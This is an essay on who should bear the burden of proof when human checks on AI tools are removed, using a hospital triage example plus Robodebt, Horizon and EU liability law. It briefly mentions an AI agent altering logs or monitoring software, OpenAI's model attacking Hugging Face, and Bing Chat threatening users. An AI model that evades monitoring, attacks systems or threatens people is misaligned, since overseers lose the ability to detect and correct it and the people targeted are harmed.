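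Steel's reply keeps the precautionary principle general but restricts how decision-makers may use it. They should avoid rules that let scientific uncertainty paralyse them, specify how much evidence of what kind of harm justifies which precaution, and keep the precaution proportional to the threat. Steel defines proportionality by two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule justifying a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of two consistent precautions.

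Suppose the board's rule is to avoid any arrangement that seriously harms more than 10 patients per 100,000. In the earlier example, the tool alone makes 20 severe errors per 100,000 patients, which is above the limit, and the tool and nurse together make 8, which is within it. But if waiting for the nurse also seriously harms 3 patients per 100,000, the total is 11. The rule then forbids keeping the nurse too, so the precaution fails the consistency test. The board could consider a different precaution, such as having the nurse check only the tool's decisions to send patients to the waiting room. The sickest patients would no longer wait for confirmation, and the nurse could still catch the worst errors.

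This seems a good answer to Sunstein, because it makes the board count the harm a precaution does. But it also brings the board close to ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Steel's approach differs most from that when the numbers are missing, and Hopster likewise defends a precautionary rule for climate decisions where cost–benefit analysis "does not deliver". Even then, scholars on both sides agree that the threat has to be a realistic possibility.

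A person's reason for concentrating on the worst case also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two. One is that nobody can assign sharp probabilities, so it is safer to assume unfavourable ones. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If the senior nurse holds the first view, 30,000 well-recorded cases should do much to change the nurse's mind. If the nurse holds the second, those cases lower the estimated probability of a disaster but not the extra weight the nurse gives it.

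### The value of keeping options open

The best argument for precaution applies even to people who are neither pessimistic nor especially averse to risk. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people might later learn that it was worth more untouched. Development would be permanent, but an untouched area could still be developed the following year. They showed that even someone who cares only about average results should count the loss of that choice against developing now.

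The hospital's figures show how this works. Dropping the nurse saves $200,000 a year if the tool is safe and loses a net $3.8 million a year if it is not. The board is 97% confident that it is safe, so the expected gain is $194,000 minus $114,000, or $80,000 a year. Suppose the decision covers two years, and a study during the first would show for certain whether the tool is safe. Ignoring the cost of the study, the board can expect these gains compared with keeping the nurse throughout:

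| Plan | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|
| Drop the nurse now, permanently | $160,000 |
| Keep the nurse for a year, learn whether the tool is safe, then decide | $194,000 |
| Keep the nurse for a year, learn nothing, then drop the nurse | $80,000 |
| Drop the nurse now, learn whether the tool is safe, and restore the nurse in the second year if it is not | $274,000 |

If removal is permanent, the board should wait, even though its confidence is already above the 95% that the simple cost formula requires. Waiting a year gives up $80,000 but avoids a possible second year with a bad tool, which saves $114,000 on average. Permanence therefore raises the required confidence from 95% to about 97.4%. If the decision covered ten years instead of two, the required confidence would be about 99.5%, because a permanent mistake would last longer while the wait would still take one year.

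The other two plans show how much the argument depends on its assumptions. If the board would learn nothing in the first year, waiting is the worst of the four plans. If the board would learn just as much without the nurse's check, and could restore it later, it should drop the check now, and the threshold returns to 95%.

### Whether removal is really irreversible

A patient's death is irreversible whether or not delay causes it, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter, although people often treat it as if it does. The board's figures already include the harm from both kinds of death, so adding a penalty for irreversibility would count the same harm twice. Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns whether the board can reverse its *decision* after it learns more.

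Human oversight can usually be restored after it is reduced, though with some difficulty. California took away Cruise's permits to operate without a driver within weeks of an accident. Michigan agreed to involve people in its fraud findings again, but only after a class action. A hospital can rehire nurses, but their check probably becomes harder to restore the longer it is gone, because the department reorganizes its desks and shifts around the tool.

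Random audits and a reserve roster of nurses would make it easier to notice a bad tool and bring the nurses back. In the example, being able to do so is worth up to $80,000 over the two years, the difference between the last plan in the table and the best plan without that ability. A department head who offers to pay for these measures out of the savings has answered much of the argument for waiting.

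Some reductions in oversight are much harder to undo than others. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it can't retrieve the copies or monitor what people do with them. If a company stops reviewing what its AI agents do on its own systems, and an agent alters the logs or the monitoring software, the company may no longer be able to discover its mistake. The case for waiting is strong in these situations even if the danger is fairly unlikely, provided that waiting produces evidence.

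### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People also keep existing arrangements for no good reason. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this status quo bias in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when it was described as the one already in place. In the early 1990s, for example, New Jersey drivers got a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid for the full right, and only about 20% paid. Pennsylvania made the full right the default, and about 75% of drivers kept it. Drivers in the two states are unlikely to have differed that much in how they felt about lawsuits.

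The same bias may partly explain a hospital's defence of its nurse. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for it. The test asks someone who thinks it would be bad to reduce something whether it would be good to increase it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best. The senior nurse opposes less checking, so the board should ask whether the hospital ought to have more, such as a second nurse or twice as long for each patient. There may be a good reason to stop at one nurse. The first might catch most of the errors that anyone could catch at the desk, so a second would add little.

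The hospital can also ask whether it would introduce the check if it did not already exist. In the example, the nurse prevents 12 severe errors per 100,000 patients. With 73,000 patients a year, that is nearly nine errors for $200,000, or about $23,000 each. Most hospitals would pay that, so the check passes. But if the nurse caught only one of the tool's 20 errors per 100,000 patients, each error prevented would cost about $270,000. The hospital might well find a better use for the money, and having always had a nurse would not be a reason to keep spending it.

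Failing this second test doesn't prove that the check should go. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost or risk of a change can justify leaving things alone. Removing a nurse means retraining staff and moving patients to a new process, and the nurse may do useful things that nobody has listed. These reasons justify demanding somewhat more evidence for removing a check than for declining to add one, but they don't justify keeping a check whatever its drawbacks.

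The test also applies to a tool that has always run without a person. If the department head opposes adding a nurse, the board can ask whether they would remove one who was already catching nine severe errors a year. Status quo bias favours whichever arrangement came first, and as AI spreads, the first arrangement will often be one without a person.

### What waiting can cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many lives Americans might lose by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, using about 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands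 more over several decades.

If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year. For early release to save hundreds of thousands, the cars would have to spread much further and become much safer, and early release would have to make this happen sooner. That is plausible, because developers learn from driving on real roads. But if a few terrible crashes led to a ban, early release could delay the improvement instead.

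The study also assumes that regulators can tell when the cars are 10% safer. Showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 50 billion miles of driving, by the formula in RAND's earlier study of test driving. A regulator might therefore approve cars it believed were 10% safer when they were really 10% more dangerous. Kalra and Groves make a good case against demanding near-perfection, but they don't show that a regulator should approve cars on a developer's word. Waymo's gradual expansion suggests a middle course. The company could not have built its present record if a rule had required that record in advance.

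A fixed standard of proof can also be too strict in one case and too lax in another. Drug trials commonly allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect passes. In a 2019 paper, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what this figure should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The best figure was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and just over 1% for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly.

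The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact figures, which depend on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose only 10 in 100 work, and the trials detect 9 of those. If a quarter of the other 90 passed, about 70% of the approved drugs would be useless. If the usual 2.5% passed, the share would be 20%. Dying patients might still prefer the looser rule, but they would have to choose among many more useless drugs, most of them with side effects. A looser standard would also give companies less reason to run good trials.

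A hospital that set one standard for all its automated tools would make both of these mistakes, which the L/(L + B) threshold avoids.

### The debate over evidence in AI policy

AI researchers have had a similar argument about regulation. In September 2024, during the dispute over California's AI safety bill SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the danger might do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to study *marginal* risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing technology such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month, saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

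Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they find crude prejudice in a chatbot's answers more readily than subtle bias.

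New kinds of disaster leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed, because a shuttle that failed one flight in four would still have about a 7.5% chance of nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to delay regulation, and complain that Bommasani and colleagues' article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know about such ties. But the comparison with tobacco is the weakest part of the reply, since a demand for evidence can be reasonable even when people with bad motives have made similar demands.

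Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them register powerful models, assess risks, report incidents and accept outside testing. They concede that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. Process rules fit Arrow and Fisher's argument well, since a reporting rule, for example, is easy to repeal and the government learns from it in the meantime.

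Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That assessment is fair for companies that spend billions of dollars on a model, but less so for a hospital with hundreds of minor tools.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for transparency, early warning systems and an agreed plan that matches possible findings to policy responses. In 2025 they and a few others acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much to restrict AI before that evidence is available. Some of it has since emerged by accident, as with the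 Hugging Face break-in.

Neither side was writing about human checks, and a high standard for "committal" policy could favour either party in the hospital. The senior nurse has to produce the evidence if the board sees requiring a nurse as the committal policy, and the department head does if the board sees dropping the nurse that way. The distinction between process and substance is more helpful. Even a board that thinks the case for a nurse is too weak to keep one can insist on records of the tool's decisions, random audits and reports of serious errors, because without them it could never find out that it was wrong.

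### When a precautionary default helps

A precautionary default is most useful when the delay is likely to produce an answer. In the two-year example, waiting was better than permanent removal because the study was certain to settle the question. If the study had less than about a 70% chance of settling it, the board would do better to remove the nurse's check at once. Because of the evidence trap, there is almost no chance of an answer from a year in which the nurse only confirms the tool's outputs. A year of recorded comparisons is much more likely to produce one. A board that keeps the check because it lacks evidence should therefore start the study on the same day.

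The board also has to track the harm the delay causes, or caution will always look harmless. It could record how long each confirmation takes and have doctors review the cases in which a very sick patient waited longest.

A default that was right when the board adopted it can become wrong. Suppose that after two years of updates, the tool alone makes 9 severe errors per 100,000 patients, while the tool and the nurse together still make 8. The nurse now prevents less than one severe error a year, at a cost of about $270,000 per error prevented, and the board will keep paying this unless it reviews the default. AI is improving quickly enough that a yearly review seems reasonable for an important check. The nurse should stay until the board has decided, because if the check lapsed automatically on the review date, the tool would run without oversight whenever the board was too busy to conduct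 the review.

Frequent reviews also give an unsafe tool more chances to pass by luck. If the tool has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the department head may try again every year, the tool has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five years. The board can limit this risk by adding each year's cases to the earlier ones, for as long as the software stays the same, instead of letting the department head start afresh after every failure.

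## Who should carry the burden

So far the hospital's board has put the burden of proof on the department head, because the department head proposed dropping the triage nurse. The Supreme Court relied on a similar rule in *Schaffer*. But the rule is easy to evade. If the developer releases an update that lets the tool place patients by itself unless a hospital switches the feature off, the senior nurse becomes the one asking for change. The board needs a better reason for deciding who bears the burden.

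### Five candidates

Four principles seem relevant to choosing among the five parties that might carry the burden. It could go to whoever holds the evidence, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whoever gains from removing the human check, or whoever can afford to produce proof.

| Candidate | Evidence it holds | Harm it can prevent cheaply | Gain from dropping the nurse | Can it afford proof? |
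|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, test data, known faults | Faults in the tool | A more valuable product | Usually, by spreading the cost over many customers |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Workloads, local patients, outcomes | Bad staffing and procedures | The nurse's salary | A large hospital can, a small clinic often can't |
| Regulator | What others report to it | Little, except by stopping use | None directly | If the government funds it |
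| Overseer (the nurse) | Daily experience of the tool's mistakes | Errors the nurse has time and authority to correct | Less routine work, or no job | No |
| Person affected (the patient) | The facts of their own case | Very little | Perhaps a shorter wait | Rarely |

American chemicals law shows what can go wrong when the regulator carries the burden, even though the regulator seems a natural choice because it has no stake in the tool. Under a 1976 statute, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. It also needed some evidence of risk before it could order the manufacturer to run tests. In 1991 a court threw out most of an asbestos ban that the agency had worked on for about ten years. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

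The nurse and the patient rank worst in the table, yet each knows things that nobody else does. They should be able to start an inquiry with a few files or one bad experience, without having to prove their case.

### Where the principles conflict

That leaves the developer and the hospital. The hospital gains from dropping the nurse, but the developer has most of the test data. If the hospital carries the whole burden, a safe tool may stay under supervision only because its developer won't share the results. If the developer carries it, it has to vouch for night shifts it doesn't control. A large hospital chain can get the data by refusing to buy the tool without it. A small hospital probably can't, so there is a good case for a law requiring the developer to share it.

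The principle of cheapest prevention, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, doesn't pick a single party either. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses it to argue that developers should bear the burden, because it costs less to build an understandable system once than to have every user make up for an obscure one. Suppose a reliable low-confidence warning costs the developer $500,000 and 100 hospitals use the tool. That is $5,000 per hospital, and no hospital could build its own for that amount. But the developer can't stop a hospital from giving each nurse twice as many patients. The principle works better if the board applies it to each danger separately.

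Ability to pay can conflict with all the other grounds for assigning the burden. A rural clinic with 20 patients a day would need about four years to see 30,000. Excusing it from the burden of proof would leave its patients with less protection because their clinic is small. It would be fairer to let the clinic combine evidence from similar places with a short local test. When a party can't afford to gather evidence, helping it pay is better than letting it win without any.

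### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia put the burden on the people affected. A scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches and could require employers to hand over pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch, which was often several years old. If they didn't, the system usually spread the yearly figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

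Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The averaging spread those earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing. It therefore produced a debt for someone who had reported honestly but worked irregularly, as people who need benefits often do.

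Australian law had never required recipients to disprove their debts. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. A judge of that court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. So an administrative change had reversed the burden of proof without any change in the statute. The change also made it easier to accuse people. The agency had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its peak Robodebt raised about that many in a week.

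Benefit systems reasonably ask people to report their income, because recipients know their own work history best. But that didn't justify putting the burden of proof on recipients here, because they had already reported their income and the government could still get the records from employers. Every other principle also counted against it, since the savings went to the government and many recipients could hardly afford to dispute a debt.

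Some did appeal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a loss would have been public and binding, and kept using the method on everyone else. An independent judge was therefore of little use while each ruling protected only the person who had appealed.

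### The Horizon prosecutions

In England, sub-postmasters run local post office branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

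Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. In 1995, the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, that this duty was "somewhat onerous", according to Computer Weekly. The Commission recommended repealing it, and Parliament did. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

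In theory, the presumption is easy to rebut. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, anyone who shows that the software *may* have malfunctioned moves the burden back to the party relying on it. But a sub-postmaster had access only to the screen in the branch. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry defendants struggled to get the system logs and error reports they needed. A burden of production can be as hard to meet as a burden of persuasion if the other side holds all the evidence.

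It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody cited the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The old rule also wasn't very demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working.

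These points weaken the claim that the presumption caused the scandal, but they don't make the presumption a good rule. When the defendant has to raise the doubt, a prosecutor who hides the error logs is more likely to win. If the prosecutor had to prove reliability with those logs, hiding them would lose the case, provided the court also required more than a store detective's word.

#### Reform so far

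The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. A shortfall calculated by Horizon would then need special proof, but a text message would not.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption and replaced it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. They would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

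This design seems sensible because it requires proof only when there is a real dispute. It also answers much of the objection about delay, which is serious because a fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, adds that the courts would soon settle what proof they expect, which should reduce the work over time. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function.

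Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, and he noted that this would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could make a case against a system without proper access to it. Rules that require early disclosure of error logs would help with access, but they would not settle who loses when the logs are missing or nobody can interpret them.

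Probable Futures, a group of academics, wants both developers and prosecutors to have to prove reliability. The developer has the technical evidence but isn't a party to the trial, so the prosecutor should lose if a developer such as Fujitsu refuses to explain its software. Prosecutors would then have a reason to insist on an explanation before relying on the software.

### Overseers who take the blame

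The person who watches an AI system may have to answer for its failures. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Htin describes how Uber settled with the victim's family, whereas prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

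The driver did something wrong and faced the criminal charge. But Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash. People are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and the second person had been there partly to help with this. Nobody outside Uber had required the company to show that one person could do the job.

An overseer may also be blamed whatever they decide. Htin gives the example of a social worker who uses a risk score. If the social worker overrides the score and a child dies, people ask why they ignored the data. If the social worker follows a score that turns out to be biased, they have enforced the bias.

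In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies should stop treating the user as the safety mechanism. They studied a biology laboratory testing AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Some failures looked like success, such as a plausible plot whose labels had shifted by one frame. They conclude that an overseer must know what the system can do, see clearly enough what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. A pause button provides only part of that control, and it is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

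Passi and Singh would divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would let users trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Deployers would give overseers time, training and authority and, before adopting a system, would obtain access to incident records and a right to independent review. Passi and Singh base this on close observation of scientists at work, and they haven't tested whether the recommendations reduce errors. But they are surely right that the nurse can't supply any of these conditions alone.

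Shared responsibility still needs a rule for who must prove fault when something goes wrong. One option is to presume that the overseer is not to blame. The hospital could rebut this by showing that the nurse had the time, information and authority to catch the error and carelessly failed to. The evidence should include workloads and results from tests with planted errors, because a single case reveals little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that over-reliance on a machine is hard to prove, partly because for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was.

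### Moving the burden after harm

A legislator could let the hospital drop the nurse while making it easier for injured patients to claim compensation. Claimants normally have to prove their case. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three routes. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that a risk the defendant is responsible for caused the harm. Product liability falls in between, because the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

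AI makes most of this harder to prove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues worked through imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed the defendant cooperated and handed over its documents, training data and logs. An expert would still struggle, because the system's behaviour comes from statistical patterns that nobody wrote down, and the system may have changed since it went on sale. A right to see the evidence is therefore not always enough, and they recommend easing the victim's burden of proof as well.

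The EU's new Product Liability Directive does both. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date, including software. Suppose a triage tool sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room, and the patient sues the developer. The claim then works as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
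2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It does the same if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the tool was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity, the patient has only to show that a defect, or the causal link, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.

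The developer can rebut each presumption. Htin's account of the directive omits the word "likely", which makes it sound as if complexity alone were enough. How much the "likely" standard helps claimants depends on the country. German courts normally require something close to personal conviction, so the standard makes a claimant's task considerably easier there. Irish courts already ask only what is more probable than not, so it may add little.

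The directive mostly affects developers. A hospital that uses the tool isn't its manufacturer, so a patient who blames the hospital for removing the nurse has to rely on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including those against users of AI. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, finds no replacement under consideration. It may therefore be easier to sue the company that built the tool than the organisation that chose to leave it unsupervised.

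The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would do nothing for someone with a false welfare debt. It probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI's model attacked it before the model was on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that such incidents have led several members of the European Parliament to call again for rules on AI liability.

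### Whether liability can replace proof in advance

Liability has advantages over requiring proof beforehand. It doesn't delay good tools, and it leaves the decision to the people who know the hospital best, provided they expect to pay for their mistakes. It also covers reductions in oversight that nobody proposes, such as those caused by a hiring freeze, because a patient who is harmed as a result can still sue.

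The weakness is that organisations rarely pay for all the harm they do. In the earlier example, dropping the nurse saves $200,000 a year and an unsafe tool does $4 million of harm. A board that counted all of that harm would need to be 95% confident that the tool was safe before dropping the nurse. Suppose only one injured patient in five finds out what happened, sues and wins. The hospital then expects to pay $800,000 if the tool is unsafe. If it cared only about money, it would drop the nurse once it was more than 75% confident. If only one in twenty won, the expected payments would equal the savings, and the hospital would have no financial reason to test the tool.

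Higher payments could correct this in theory. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, derives a general rule for how much a provider's contractual guarantee must pay. If the customer can prove a failure only half the time, the provider must promise twice the loss for the customer to break even on average. But American courts tend not to enforce promises that go well beyond compensation. The provider must also have the money, and Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which leaves some providers with only their own capital to back such promises.

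Compensation also comes late, and although late payment can make up for much of a financial loss, it cannot make up for a death. The Australian government agreed in September 2025 to pay Robodebt's victims a further A$475 million, almost six years after conceding that its method was unlawful.

Liability can probably replace proof in advance when the harm is mostly financial, the victim will notice it, and the defendant can pay. Loans fit these conditions better than triage does. An AI company whose model could cause a catastrophe might meet none of them, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns. In that case, liability is still useful alongside proof in advance, because it gives the company a reason to keep good records and to be honest in that proof.

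### Splitting the burden

No candidate does best on all four principles, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer would have to hand over its test data and a list of known faults, and give notice of every update. The hospital would add its own evidence about patients and staffing, and would have to persuade an independent body that the tool can work without the nurse. If that body remained unconvinced, the nurse would stay. The nurse or a patient could trigger a review with a plausible report of harm.

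The burden of persuasion belongs with the hospital because the hospital decides to remove the nurse and can bring the nurse back. The hospital can also press the developer for data, since a tool without data will never meet the burden. If the developer sells a product that has no place for a human check, or removes the check through an update, it has made the decision itself and should carry the burden. An AI company that uses its own models internally is both developer and deployer, so it carries the whole burden.

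Who judges matters at least as much as who must persuade the judge. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted sub-postmasters, and it also owned the evidence. Green would give the public or an elected body the final say on government algorithms, an arrangement better suited to questions of values than to disputes over error rates. METR's reviews of Anthropic brought in outside experts who had no power to stop anything. A judge needs both expertise and that power, and should not depend for its income on the organisation it judges.

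Good experimental evidence supports that last condition. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The effect on AI reviews might be smaller, because measuring pollution is easier than judging a safety case. But AI reviewers face the same temptation to please a client, and a regulator could copy the arrangement by charging every developer a fee and choosing the reviewers itself.

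Such a system would be expensive, so minor tools should never reach the independent body, and liability can cover most of them. For triage, hospitals can share the developer's evidence, so each pays only for evidence from its own site. The independent body may also be too slow or too strict. A deadline would help, provided that the body must explain any delay and the tool is not approved automatically when the deadline passes.

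Developers will say that their data are secret, and some are. The Product Liability Directive already provides for judges to handle trade secrets without publishing them, and an independent body can do the same. But an objector can't challenge evidence they can't see, so the senior nurse could nominate an expert to read the confidential evidence and argue against it. The error rates and the list of known faults should be public in any case. Sub-postmasters who had known of Horizon's faults would have had evidence to show the court.

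The advantage to large firms is harder to remove. If a convincing trial costs $3 million, a developer with 300 hospital customers pays $10,000 per customer, while one with 10 pays $300,000. Small developers should still have to prove as much as large ones, because their patients are just as vulnerable. A public body could maintain a set of past cases on which any developer can test its tool, or pay for trials that compare several tools at once. That would reduce the difference in cost but not remove it. Large developers may also come to favour heavy burdens because smaller rivals can't meet them, so the independent body should check that each test it requires could change its decision.
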